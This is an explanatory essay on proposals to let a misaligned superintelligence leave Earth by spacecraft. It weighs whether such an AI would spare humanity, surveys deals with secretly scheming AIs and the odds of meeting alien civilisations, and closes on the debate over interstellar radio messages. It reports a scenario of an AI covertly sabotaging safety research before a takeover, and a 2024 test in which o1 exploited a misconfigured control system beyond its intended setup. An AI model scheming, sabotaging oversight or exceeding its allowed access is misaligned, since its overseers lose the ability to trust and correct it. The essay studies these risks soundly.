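The Moon proposals depend on holding an AI that may not want to be held. A proposal called "Plan B" would instead give a superintelligence a spacecraft. Its supporters expect the AI to leave by choice, because space has more to offer it than Earth does. This would be exile, since nobody could call the AI back. Leaving aside what it might do to anyone it met, would the people it left behind be safe?

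### The argument for opening the door

Plan A is alignment, which means giving an AI goals that its makers would endorse. Plan B is for the case where alignment fails and no prison is strong enough. It rests on five premises:

1. A superintelligence will want energy and materials whatever its goals are, because they help with almost anything.
2. Earth has a limited supply, and people already use much of it, so an AI that stays will come into conflict with them.
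3. Space has vastly more.
4. An AI with a spacecraft, and the skill to live off what it finds, will therefore go.
5. Once it has gone, it will leave Earth alone.

The first four premises concern whether the AI leaves. Only the fifth protects anyone, and it doesn't follow from the others.

The roboticist Hans Moravec described this idea in *The Age of Robots* (1993), before it had a name. He pictured Earth as a comfortable retirement home for humanity, paid for by taxes on robot companies. Anyone who wanted to become a machine of unlimited power would have to give up the right to live there. He considered superintelligence "too dangerous for Earth", but thought it could grow in space for ages without making much difference to the galaxy.

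Moravec thought the exiles could become dangerous and that Earth might need a planetary defence. The companies' robots would start out with built-in laws, but these would matter less as the machines redesigned themselves far from human voters. In a 1995 Wired interview, preserved in Elon University's predictions database, he imagined a company going bankrupt and leaving its research division unsupervised in space. The result would be "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife" that turned all the local materials into machines and used all the available solar energy, which people also need. He expected the machines to compete fairly peacefully with one another.

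The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has made similar predictions. Axios (2017) quotes him as expecting AIs to "march out to where the resources are". In a speech the same year, reported in TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017), he pointed out that Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light and added, "It's not going to stay like that." This supports the third premise but counts against the fifth, because an AI that goes into space to collect the rest of the sunlight might collect Earth's share as well.

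*Economic Topology, ASI, and the Separation Equilibrium* presents the most hopeful version of this idea. It predicts that people and superintelligence will end up with parallel economies that hardly interact. To future humans, it might seem as if superintelligence had never happened. Even if that outcome is stable, people would first have to survive the period when the AI was still growing on Earth.

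### Why the AI might take both

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, argues that an AI can mine asteroids and still interfere with people. If it is indifferent to people, he says, it will use Earth's resources whenever they are worth more than the effort of collecting them, however much there is elsewhere. Similarly, people know that asteroids contain metal but still dig mines in Australia.

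Earth is also where the AI would start. The hosts of the podcast Bankless asked Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, why an AI couldn't simply "blast off" and leave everyone alone. He replies in *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A* that it could if it wanted to, but that it could colonise the universe slightly sooner if it first used up the accessible energy on Earth's surface. Starting sooner matters because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying distant galaxies permanently out of reach.

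Burning Earth's biosphere for energy may not gain the AI much. Soares recalls that burning a square metre of living things yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area, though he admits he hasn't redone the calculation for years. At that rate, burning the whole biosphere would give the AI about ten days' worth of sunlight. An indifferent AI would still take that energy, but one with even a weak reason to hold back might not.

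Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in the comments that careless industry is a bigger danger than burning the biosphere or blocking the Sun. An AI building factories as fast as possible could wreck the climate before leaving. Christiano guesses that keeping Earth livable would delay it by more like a month than a year. A lone AI could easily accept that delay. But if several AIs were fighting over the solar system, a lead of a few days might decide which of them got most of it, so none could risk the delay. Plan B would therefore be more dangerous with several AIs leaving at once than with one.

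People who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first. Soares thinks it would be easier for the AI to kill everyone than to watch them forever. Christiano disagrees, and estimates that an advanced civilisation could make people harmless using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter suggests that such a civilisation could assign several superintelligent police to each person using trivial resources. People might survive under such a guard, but the AI would still be policing Earth.

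### The price of a little sunlight

Suppose the AI does go, and eventually surrounds the Sun with collectors, a structure known as a Dyson sphere. Earth would freeze unless the AI left a gap for it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, works out what the gap would cost. From the Sun, Earth looks like a disc of radius *R*, while the Sun's light spreads over a sphere whose radius is the distance *d* between them. The share that hits Earth is

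*πR*² / 4*πd*² = (*R* / 2*d*)² ≈ (6.4 × 10⁶ m / 3.0 × 10¹¹ m)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or slightly less than one part in two billion. This is a minimum, because it assumes a gap that follows Earth around its orbit. A permanent gap all the way round would cost at least one part in 23,000.

Yudkowsky compares the AI to Bernard Arnault, the luxury-goods billionaire, whose fortune he puts at $170 billion. The same fraction of that fortune is about $77, which Arnault does not send to everyone who would like it. He might spend $77 on something, but he would do it because he wanted the thing, and his wealth would have little to do with it.

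The same point holds even when the AI would have to give up much less. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth, not counting the much larger amount needed to grow their food. An AI that wanted people alive could keep them alive even in a much smaller solar system, but the size of ours gives an indifferent AI no reason to do so.

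Perhaps people could buy their sunlight from the superintelligence. Two countries can gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Working alone, Freedonia needs 26 hours of labour and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia makes 30 extra buns and trades them to Sylvania for 15 hot dogs, Freedonia needs only 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

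But the example assumes that the Sylvanians will survive and keep their land. If people could use Earth's sunlight to make goods worth one unit to the AI, and the AI could use it to make goods worth a thousand, the AI would lose 999 units by leaving the sunlight to people and trading for those goods. Horses could still do useful work after the car was invented, but that did not save the ones whose work was worth less than their hay.

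### How little caring would be enough

Yudkowsky's calculation also shows how little an AI would have to care about Earth to spare it. Suppose the AI would give up at most a share *w* of its resources to keep Earth as it is, and that keeping it requires a share *c*. The AI spares Earth if *w* is greater than *c*. While Earth is all the AI has, *c* is close to 1, and only an AI devoted to humanity would spare it. Once the AI can draw on the whole Sun, *c* may be as low as 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

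This is the best argument for Plan B, because access to space could make an AI safe even if it cares only very slightly about people. It is also a reason to build up industry in space before the AI needs it, so that *c* falls early. The economics writer Noah Smith, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on AI existential risk* (2025), recommends developing space faster for much the same reason, so that people and AIs have less to compete over. But if *w* is zero, no value of *c* is low enough to make the AI safe, and the new factories would only make it stronger.

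Christiano thinks *w* may well be above zero. He estimates that killing everyone would gain the AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and he notes that people would gladly spend more than that on things they barely care about, including the good treatment of fictional characters. Training leaves an AI with a messy set of preferences, and one of them could easily concern the civilisation that made it. But the AI might also dislike people slightly, or want Earth in particular for a giant data centre.

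Soares replies that getting an AI to care about people even slightly, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as aligning it completely. Yudkowsky told Bankless that a computer that runs Windows 11 only a tiny fraction of the time still needs all of Windows 11. The comparison works if somebody has to deliberately build concern for people into the AI. It is less convincing as an answer to Christiano, who thinks some concern could arise by accident.

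Soares has a better answer to that. He considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about "something kinda like humans", but expects it to build an improved imitation instead of keeping the originals. People who set out to preserve nature might likewise end up redesigning it to stop wild animals from suffering. So the two of them mostly disagree about whether an AI that came to care about people by accident would care about them as they actually are, and continue to do so, which giving it a spacecraft would not affect.

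An AI with modest desires might leave people alone even if it didn't care about them. Smith argues that an AI able to rewrite its own desires could make itself content with very little, and would have no use for endless land and energy. Yudkowsky replies that if an OpenAI model escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another. This is a serious problem for Plan B, because each AI that departs peacefully leaves its developer with nothing to sell and a reason to build another. Even if each AI independently had a 90% chance of being this easygoing, the chance of getting ten in a row would be only 35%.

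Companies also train their models to be persistent. In a 2024 security test, OpenAI's model o1 was supposed to break into a server, but the server had failed to start. The model found a misconfigured control system and used it to launch a new copy of the server that printed the answer. Yudkowsky adds that even a lazy AI might build a hard-working successor, since having others do the work takes the least effort.

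### Offering a deal

If an AI doesn't want to spare people, they might offer it something in return for doing so. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) argues for deals with AIs that are secretly misaligned but still too weak to take over. In its scenario, a company automates software engineering in March 2028 with a model that would like to seize power, knows it would fail, and sabotages safety research undetected. In December the company deploys a more capable misaligned model, which eventually leads to an AI takeover.

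Redwood thinks the company should have offered to donate money to a foundation set up to serve the first model's interests. In return, the AI would demonstrate its misalignment, stop the sabotage and reveal any security holes it knew about. Most of the money would stay invested until people could reliably check whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. The foundation might then run copies of the AI, support a cause it favoured or, if leaving Earth would do no harm, launch self-replicating space probes for it.

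A weak scheming AI has few options better than a deal with people. Redwood is considering AIs with at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. Such an AI can expect its developer to replace it soon, perhaps with a model that has different goals and no reason to reward it, whereas people already exist and can negotiate openly.

How much the AI would ask for depends on how much it values additional resources. Its returns are diminishing if each additional star or computer matters less to it than the one before, and linear if twice as much is always worth twice as much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people have an 80% chance of keeping their promise, and that the AI gets nothing if they break it or if it tries to take over and fails. One AI has linear returns, while another has returns that diminish so quickly that a billionth of all future resources would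 give it 95% of everything it could want.

| Chance that a takeover would succeed | Share the linear AI would demand | Would the easily satisfied AI accept a billionth? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | over 0.6% | Yes |
| 30% | over 37.5% | Yes |
| 90% | No share is enough | No |

The easily satisfied AI values the offer at 0.8 × 0.95, or 76% of what it could want, so it accepts unless its chance of taking over is higher than that. The linear AI accepts only if 80% of the promised share exceeds its chance of taking over. Redwood expects a powerful linear AI to ignore the offer and attempt a takeover. In the last row, even the easily satisfied AI refuses, because it is more confident that it can take over than that people will keep their promise.

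### Earth for people, the cosmos for the AI

An AI with linear returns might still accept exile, because exile offers it almost everything. In one thought experiment, a planet has two species, one that wants as many paperclips as possible and one that cares only about preserving one sacred teacup. They agree that the paperclip makers will colonise the cosmos but leave untouched a sphere 100 light years across around the home planet.

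The paperclip makers also promise not to gamble with the teacup. Without that promise, they would accept a bet with a 60% chance of doubling the size of the universe and a 40% chance of destroying it, because the bet raises the expected number of paperclips by 20%. The teacup's owners would gain nothing from a bigger universe and would have a 40% chance of losing the only thing they cared about.

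If people want Earth and the AI wants everything else, both sides could do very well. The AI's share in the table would then be close to 100%, so even with linear returns it would accept a deal at a 30% chance of takeover, though it would still refuse at 90%.

But the two species on the distant planet both own property there, so each has something to give up. People do not own the cosmos, but they can offer a launch and a promise not to interfere. That offer is worth a lot to an AI stuck in a data centre and very little to one that can build its own rocket. People's descendants might also decide they want the stars after all, and an AI that foresaw this would have another reason to keep watching them.

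### Who has to trust whom

Redwood borrows the political scientist James Fearon's explanation of why rational opponents sometimes fight even when a settlement would suit both. They may hide what they know, want something they can't divide, or be unable to commit to keeping a promise. Redwood considers this inability to commit the main obstacle to deals with AIs.

An AI has good reasons to doubt a human promise. It cannot sue, so Redwood wants a foundation with trustees to act for it. Researchers also routinely deceive AIs in tests, as Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports, so the AI may take a genuine offer for another trick. An offer to leave Earth would sound more like a test than most offers. Even if the AI believed the offer, it would have to trust the developer not to sabotage the rocket. Three researchers have proposed that AI companies mark real offers with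 a credible "honest" tag and compensate AIs they have deceived for safety research.

Peter Salib, a law professor quoted by Transformer, warns that if an AI reveals that it is dangerous, its developers may modify it or keep it from being used. An AI that had left Earth would be safe from that, so it might prefer a launch to a large donation.

There is little evidence yet on what AIs would accept. Researchers from Redwood and Anthropic gave Claude 3 Opus the chance to object to tasks it disliked, in some cases with a donation of up to $4,000 to causes it chose. Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers paid. But offering money changed its behaviour no more than offering to pass its objections to Anthropic's head of model welfare. Transformer also mentions anecdotes of Claude using free computing time to draw fractals, which doesn't require leaving Earth.

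Getting the AI to keep its own promise is the harder problem. In Redwood's plan, the AI does its part first and gets most of its compensation later, so it has a reason to behave and a stake in a future that people still control. With exile, by contrast, people give the AI everything they promised at launch, and the AI then has to keep its side of the deal forever, somewhere they cannot check.

For a while, humans might still have some hold over the AI, because they could threaten to withhold spare parts or destroy its first bases if it broke the agreement. These threats would stop working as it spread across the solar system, and after that it would comply only if it wanted to. Complying would also mean giving up a smaller share of its energy as it expanded, since Earth's sunlight is a far smaller share of a galaxy's energy than of the Sun's. An AI that cared slightly about humans would therefore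 find its promise easier to keep as it grew, but nothing would stop an indifferent one from breaking it.

Moravec was more optimistic. He argued that immortal machines would remember cheating for a long time, so they would benefit from a reputation for decency. That could work among machines that need to trade with one another, but it would protect people only if the other machines cared how one of them treated a planet that had nothing to offer in trade.

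### Which AIs could leave safely

Letting a superintelligence leave could make Earth safe if the AI places some small value on leaving people alone and keeps that value as it redesigns itself. The value might be a fondness for people or a habit of keeping promises for their own sake. The AI would also need to avoid ruining the planet during its early growth, which is more likely if it has no rivals and can build in space from the start.

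An AI with limited wants would also be safe to release, if everything it built shared those limits. But it would have little reason to leave, since a data centre and guaranteed electricity might satisfy it. A schemer too weak to take over is better kept within reach, where people can withhold what they promised it until it has done what it agreed to. An indifferent AI whose wants grow as it expands is unsafe to release, because it would eventually need Earth's sunlight and be able to take it.

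A developer would rarely know which kind of AI it had. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the AI has a 50% chance of sparing Earth if people help it leave, but only a 20% chance if it breaks out and has to build its strength on Earth. Releasing it gives Earth a 50% chance of destruction. Keeping it gives Earth an 80% chance of destruction if it breaks out, so release is safer only if the chance of a breakout is above 62.5%. A copy of the AI left on Earth would weaken the case for release.

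The 50% is also hard to estimate, because much of the evidence would come from the AI. An AI that was indifferent to people but wanted the spacecraft would claim to care about them, just as a caring one would. A developer that guessed wrong would find out only after the AI was beyond its reach.

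## Who an expanding AI would meet

An AI that kept a promise to leave Earth alone could still harm others as it spread. That harm is the third term in the sum of expected harms, and it depends on how far the AI can go and who lives there. We can roughly estimate how far it can go from known physics. Estimates of who lives there range from nobody else in the observable universe to civilisations that already hold almost half of it.

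### How an AI could spread

An AI that can mine and manufacture in space could build probes that copy themselves. Each probe would land on an asteroid, build a factory from the rock and send out more probes. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculated what it would take to launch such probes at every galaxy within reach. They had a future human civilisation in mind, but their probes would carry an AI and no people. They assume the part that does the copying weighs 30 grams, partly because an acorn weighs about a gram and can grow into an oak tree. Their upper limit is 500 tonnes, taken from a detailed 1980 design.

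The energy would come from the Sun. Machines would start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury, mine the planet and put mirrors into orbit around the Sun. The mirrors would then power more mining. Even if each batch took five years, Mercury would be gone in 31 years, with most of it disappearing in the last four. Magnetic guns or lasers would then launch the probes, so each probe would need fuel only to stop.

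Stopping is expensive because the fuel needed grows exponentially with speed. A probe that weighs *m*₀ before braking and *m*₁ afterwards can shed a speed of

Δ*v* = *c* tanh(*u* ln(*m*₀ / *m*₁))

where *c* is the speed of light and *u* is the speed of the exhaust as a fraction of *c*. For a fission rocket *u* is about 0.04. Stopping 30 grams from half the speed of light then takes a probe of 31 tonnes, and stopping it from 80% would take one of 32 million tonnes. Better rockets allow faster trips:

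| Rocket used for stopping | Speed (share of light speed) | Mass of each probe | Galaxies within reach | Time to gather the launch energy | The same with a 500-tonne payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

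These times assume that mirrors surround the Sun, that a third of its light becomes usable power, and that half of that power ends up in the probes.

Armstrong and Sandberg consider rocket efficiency and dust the weakest parts of their plan. At 99% of light speed, a speck weighing about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade, so they would send 40 probes to each galaxy to be fairly sure that one arrives. The number needed rises exponentially with the amount of dust. For the most distant galaxies, their formula gives about 31 probes, but ten times as much dust would raise that to about 700 trillion. Slower probes are much less sensitive to dust, so dust is more likely to limit an AI's speed than to stop it from spreading.

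An AI could also spread by signal, as Turchin suggests. Across 100,000 light years, roughly the width of our galaxy, a signal would arrive about 1,000 years before a probe travelling at 99% of light speed. But a signal endangers only a civilisation with computers that can run what it carries, whereas a probe can also take over a planet that has only microbes or no life.

Exile by fast probe would soon be permanent because the universe is expanding. A probe aimed at the edge of the reachable region can get beyond pursuit before anyone works out which way it went. The probes would also need only two or three generations of copying to reach nearly every star, which leaves little opportunity for their goals to drift. This would help an AI that had promised to spare inhabited worlds hold its copies to the promise, but it would equally help an AI with terrible goals keep them.

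An AI might expand even if it had no use for the extra space. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that a civilisation content to leave the universe empty might still occupy it to stop others from getting there first. An exiled AI whose makers could build a rival would have this motive as soon as it left.

### Neighbours in distant galaxies

If spreading is this easy, another civilisation may already be doing it. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) estimates how far away such civilisations are, starting from the puzzle that humanity seems to have appeared very early.

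Life on Earth probably had to get through several extremely unlikely steps before it produced people. If there are *n* such "hard steps", the chance that a planet completes them all within a time *T* is proportional to *T*ⁿ. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long is 64 times as likely to complete them. Small stars can shine for trillions of years, so most advanced life should appear on their planets in the distant future. If planets can stay habitable for more than a trillion years, humanity is in the earliest 1% of advanced life.

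Hanson and colleagues explain this by proposing a deadline for civilisations like ours to appear. They suppose that some civilisations are "grabby", meaning that they expand in every direction at the same speed, visibly change the regions they hold, and last until another grabby civilisation displaces them. No new civilisation can evolve to our level inside those regions. The deadline passes once grabby civilisations have filled the universe, so a civilisation that still sees an empty sky must be early.

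The researchers estimate each of the model's three unknowns from something people can observe. They get the number of hard steps from Earth's history. If *e* steps had to fit into Earth's roughly 5.4 billion habitable years, the average gap between them, including the time left over at the end, is 5.4 / (*e* + 1) billion years. Complex life has about 1.1 billion years left, which suggests 3.9 steps, while the first life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, which suggests 12.5. They settle on six, with a plausible range of three to 12. To find how often grabby civilisations arise, they treat humanity's date as typical for a civilisation about to become grabby. The date would be just as informative if people never expanded.

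"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" infers how fast grabby civilisations expand from the fact that people see none. Slow expanders would be visible long before they arrived, and would cover areas of the sky much larger than the full Moon. Fast ones arrive soon after their light does, so almost nobody is around to see them coming. Grabby civilisations, if they exist, therefore probably expand at more than half the speed of light.

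On these estimates, grabby civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the universe. Each would eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and our descendants could meet one in 200 million to two billion years. At the galaxy density Hanson and colleagues use, neighbouring civilisations of that size would be roughly 400 million to 2.5 billion light years apart.

An AI from Earth could therefore spread for hundreds of millions of years before meeting an equal. It might first meet "quiet" civilisations, which never expand and would be much easier to harm. But the model by Hanson and colleagues implies that these are rare too. With six hard steps, the expected number of other quiet civilisations in our galaxy's history reaches one only if more than 10,000 quiet ones arise for every grabby one. If one civilisation in ten released an expanding AI, the expected number of others in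 our galaxy so far would be well below 0.01. So if an AI can easily escape and spread, it probably has few victims nearby. If civilisations were common, other AIs would already have escaped and spread, and the sky would not look empty.

That reasoning depends on expansion being visible. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines might expand with only faint signs, in which case an empty-looking sky is weaker evidence that nobody is expanding. Armstrong and Sandberg likewise thought that taking over the cosmos discreetly would be only slightly harder than doing it openly. Hanson and colleagues accept that if expanding civilisations make only subtle changes, we can no longer infer their speed from the sky. In their model, halving the speed halves the distance between civilisations but does not change the time until they meet.

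### The case that nobody is there

Some researchers think we see no signs of alien civilisations because there are none. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) examines why people expect aliens at all. People usually estimate the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, such as the rate at which stars form and the fraction of suitable planets where life begins. They normally use a single best guess for each factor, which hides how little they know.

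The researchers illustrate the problem with nine invented factors, each between 0 and 0.2, which are multiplied together to give the chance of intelligent life per star. Setting every factor to its midpoint of 0.1 gives a chance of one in a billion, or 100 expected civilisations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. The chance of finding none would then be about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But if each factor is drawn at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time, because a few low values can make the product tiny.

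The real uncertainty is far wider, above all about how life begins. Sandberg and colleagues let the rate at which life begins vary over about 200 orders of magnitude. Before taking into account that we have seen no aliens, they find a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Doing so raises these chances to 53–99.6% for the galaxy and 39–85% for the observable universe.

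Most of that spread comes from disagreement over how to interpret the absence of any sign of aliens. Hearing no radio signals from nearby stars barely changes the result, but the fact that nobody has settled our part of the galaxy changes it a lot, because by most estimates settlers could fill the galaxy in only about ten million years. If settlers could be here without our noticing, the figure for the observable universe moves back towards 38%. So "we are probably alone" is a fair summary of only the upper end of the range.

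In the invented example, the launch lowered the total harm if *r*, the chance that someone was at the destination, was under 87.5%. If anyone there could lose ten times as much, *r* had to be under 8.75%. Sandberg and colleagues' figures imply a 15% to 61% chance that someone else exists in the observable universe. The launch would lower the total harm in the first case and raise it in the second if *r* were anywhere in that range.

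These probabilities need two corrections, though. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that even probes travelling at 99% of light speed could reach only about 2.4% of the bright galaxies in the observable universe, which lowers *r*. New civilisations could also arise in the billions of years before the probes arrived, which raises it.

### If others would have used the resources

If people died out and no AI ever left Earth, other civilisations would eventually claim 84% of the resources that our descendants could have used, according to *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources*, a 2025 post. A more cautious estimate of how common civilisations are lowers this to 64%.

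*Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI*, from the same series, concludes that a misaligned AI that spreads is worse than extinction without one, because the AI takes galaxies that other civilisations might have put to good use. The post gives an aligned future a value of 1 and a future under a misaligned AI a value of 0. It assumes that, if nobody leaves Earth, other civilisations will produce 75% of the value expected from a civilisation that started on Earth. This figure combines the 84% with a guess that they would use each galaxy about 90% as well.

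The size of the loss depends on how often aliens solve alignment, and the post assumes they do so about as often as humans. In its optimistic scenario, humans have a 50% chance of aligning their AI, and a misaligned AI has a 50% chance of spreading. Leaving the galaxies to aliens is then worth about 0.5, and a misaligned AI would destroy all of that value. In the pessimistic scenario, humans have a 1% chance of aligning their AI. Leaving the galaxies to aliens is then worth only about 0.015, because most aliens would lose control of their AIs too.

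The post recommends more work on preventing misaligned AIs from spreading. One suggestion is to train early AIs to actively prefer not to colonise space, and to remove this preference once people can reliably correct them. It calls this approach "Plan B", which is also the name of the opposite proposal, to give a superintelligence a spacecraft.

The 84% is open to doubt because it assumes evidential decision theory, which counts both the effects of a choice and what it reveals about the choices of others. Here, the others are exact copies of the person deciding who live elsewhere in a vast universe. Universes with more civilisations contain more copies, so the calculation gives those universes extra weight. According to the post, the claim is "mostly incorrect" under causal decision theory, which counts only a choice's effects. Without the copies, most of the weight goes to universes where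 Earth is alone, because Earth's civilisation has the most to gain there. Because of this weighting, the 84% is not the probability that an exiled AI would deprive anyone of anything.

Toby Ord, one of the three researchers behind the Drake equation study, thinks we are probably alone in the part of the universe that anything from Earth could affect. But he considers the alternative plausible enough to analyse, according to *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, which introduces the series and lists reasons aliens might use the resources worse than people would. For instance, people are more likely to act on human values and may be unusually compassionate. Others think humans could cause more suffering. The 90% is little more than a guess, because nobody has an alien civilisation to compare with ours.

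Delay could also make the figure too high, since some resources would decay before other civilizations arrived. But Earth should stay habitable for another one to two billion years, and another intelligent species could evolve here after humans are gone. A misaligned AI could take that species' future too, even in a universe with no aliens.

The comparison needs much less than 84%. If a misaligned AI's future is worth nothing, any chance that others would have used the galaxies well makes the AI's expansion worse than extinction. The philosopher William MacAskill has noted that expansion would be worse still if the AI filled the galaxies with suffering. But if the AI produced something of value, perhaps by accident, extinction might be the worse outcome.

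### Warning the neighbours by radio

If a dangerous AI might leave Earth, people could first try to warn anyone it might meet. The forum post that imagined an AI travelling by radio proposes a message telling listeners never to run code or build anything from a signal from Earth until they have checked that no hostile AI controls the planet. The warning might also protect people on Earth, because an AI that expected its neighbours to be on guard would have less to gain from a takeover. The senders could also ask listeners to treat an AI better if it had treated its creators well.

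*Mitigating the damage from unaligned ASI by cooperating with aliens* proposes sending alien civilisations what people know about alignment, along with a commitment that any aligned superintelligence from Earth will oppose AIs not aligned with their own makers. That superintelligence would cooperate with civilisations that make the same commitment and oppose those that heard the message but did not make it. If enough civilisations joined, a misaligned AI on Earth might adjust its goals in people's favour to avoid a later war.

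Distance is a problem for both plans. According to the second proposal, Earth's signals are legible for a few hundred light years at most. Sandberg and colleagues cite higher estimates for powerful deliberate transmissions, from about 100 to 4,800 light years. Hanson and colleagues estimate that the nearest grabby civilisations would be hundreds of millions of light years away. The forum post suggests aiming at the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away, but a signal that spreads out evenly would be about 70 million times fainter there than at 300 light years.

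A nearby civilisation could perhaps hear the warning but would have little time to use it. If the AI left 20 years after the message and travelled at 99% of light speed, a civilisation 300 light years away would have 23 years to prepare. If the AI sent a signal instead, the civilisation would have 20 years. Listeners in Andromeda would have about 25,000 years before the probes arrived, but they are much less likely to hear the warning.

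The message would also have to explain AI, values and commitments to beings who share no language with us, and its proponent admits to having no method. The warning would ask strangers to trust a planet that had just told them not to. If people later built a safe AI, it would have trouble convincing anyone. Nor would an AI on Earth be easy to deter, since it could calculate how few listeners the signal had reached. The proponent suspects that sending the message might require an aligned superintelligence, and anyone who had one would have much less need to send it. (Any broadcast also raises the general dispute over announcing ourselves to strangers.)

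### Settlers and later generations

An AI exiled from Earth may be most likely to meet humans. If people ever settle other planets or stars, they will probably start with the nearest, and so would the AI. A ship that left a century after the AI and travelled at the same speed would reach every star a century after it. If one generation gave an AI the cosmos in exchange for keeping Earth, its descendants would lose the chance to live anywhere else.

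Settling many worlds usually makes a species safer, because an asteroid or a nuclear war on one planet does not affect the others. JordanStone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, argues that this protection fails against threats that spread by themselves. Self-copying machines could follow settlers from star to star, and a hostile superintelligence could build such machines or worse. JordanStone guesses that self-copying machines would have a 75% chance of ending a galactic civilisation, and a hostile superintelligence an 80% chance. JordanStone also expects someone to release such a threat eventually, because there would be a huge number of settlements and messages between them would take years.

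The percentages are personal guesses, and the yearly risk might keep falling, which weakens both the claim that disaster is nearly certain and the claim that a sealed AI must escape. Exile would still put settlers at a disadvantage, because the AI would be there before them.

The AI could also harm people who stay on Earth, including those born long after the launch. If it ever came back, that might be thousands of years later, when it was much stronger and nobody remembered how it worked.

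In the invented example, harm on Earth and from the move came to 3 units after the launch, compared with 10 if the AI stayed. The launch therefore reduces the total only if the expected harm to everyone else is below 7. The table keeps the invented 10% chance that the AI harms whoever it meets:

| Who the AI meets | Expected harm to them | Total (10 if the AI stays) | What could change the result |
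|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 3 | Life might have evolved there later |
| Microbes only | 10% of the value of their world | Below 10 if their world is worth less than 70 units | How much microbes matter, and what might have evolved from them |
| Civilisations far away | 8 for each one that could lose 80 units | 11 with one civilisation, 83 with ten | They may be strong enough to resist by the time the AI arrives |
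| Our own descendants | 8 if settlers could lose 80 units, 80 if they could lose 800 | 11 or 83 | Whether people settle space, and how many live there |

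## The dispute over sending messages to other civilisations

People have been sending radio messages to possible civilisations around other stars since 1974, and have argued about it for just as long. A radio message threatens its receivers far less than an exiled AI would, but in both cases the sender can't take back what was sent and doesn't know who will receive it.

### What people have sent

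Frank Drake, Carl Sagan and their colleagues sent the first message from the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico on 16 November 1974. The three-minute transmission carried 1,679 bits, which form a simple picture, towards M13, a star cluster about 24,000 light years away. NASA's *A Message from Earth* (2026) calls the attempt mostly ceremonial. Wright, Haramia and Swiney (2022) say in *Geopolitical Implications of a Successful SETI Program* that the message was probably too brief for anyone to detect and that researchers now think it too obscure even for other humans to understand.

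The next large messages came from a 70-metre dish near Yevpatoria in Crimea, where the Russian radio engineer Alexander Zaitsev helped run three projects between 1999 and 2003. Zaitsev describes the first as a kind of encyclopedia in *Messaging to Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*. The second included music played on a theremin, an electronic instrument whose nearly pure tones should be easier to pick out of the noise. In 2017 a Barcelona music festival sent songs to Luyten's Star from a radar in Norway. METI International, a group led by the astronomer Douglas Vakoch, added a lesson in mathematics and science, according to Scientific American's *New Keys to Help Extraterrestrials Unlock Our Messages*.

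| Message | Sent | Target | Transmitter power | Arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arecibo message | 1974 | M13, about 24,000 light years | 460 kW | Around the year 26,000 |
| Cosmic Call 1 | 1999 | Four stars, 52 to 71 light years | 150 kW | 2051 to 2069 |
| Teen Age Message | 2001 | Six stars, 46 to 69 light years | 100 kW | 2047 to 2070 |
| Cosmic Call 2 | 2003 | Five stars, 33 to 46 light years | 150 kW | 2036 to 2049 |
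| Across the Universe (a Beatles song) | 2008 | Polaris, 433 light years | 18 kW | Around 2440 |
| Sónar Calling | 2017 and 2018 | Luyten's Star, 12.4 light years | 2,000 kW at peak | 2030 and 2031 |

The first four powers are averages, worked out from Zaitsev's figures for energy and duration.

On 31 May 2025 the European Space Agency and the Vienna Tourist Board transmitted a live performance of *The Blue Danube* from a 35-metre dish in Spain. ESA (2025) calls this a symbolic gesture and does not name a target star. The signal passed Voyager 1 after 23 hours and 3 minutes, and by December 2026 it was about 1.5 light years away.

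Nobody has answered, but of the messages to particular stars on the *List of interstellar radio messages*, only one, sent to Altair in 1983, could have brought a reply by now. Altair is 16.7 light years away, so an immediate answer would have arrived in early 2017. Starr (2026) reports in *Astronomers Searched 33 Planetary Systems For Alien Signals. One Caught Their Attention* that, in September 2026, astronomers still had no concrete sign of life beyond Earth.

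### The case for sending

Zaitsev mainly argues that if every civilisation listens and none transmits, no search will ever find anything. Somebody therefore has to transmit, and people who listen without sending are relying on others to take the risk. He also sees a message as a gift, because its receivers would learn that they are not alone, though he admits that this argument persuades few people.

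The argument shows that someone has to send messages, but not that we should. It also applies only to deliberate messages. As Wright and colleagues point out, SETI researchers also look for artificial gases in planetary atmospheres and industrial waste heat, which a civilisation may produce without wanting to be found.

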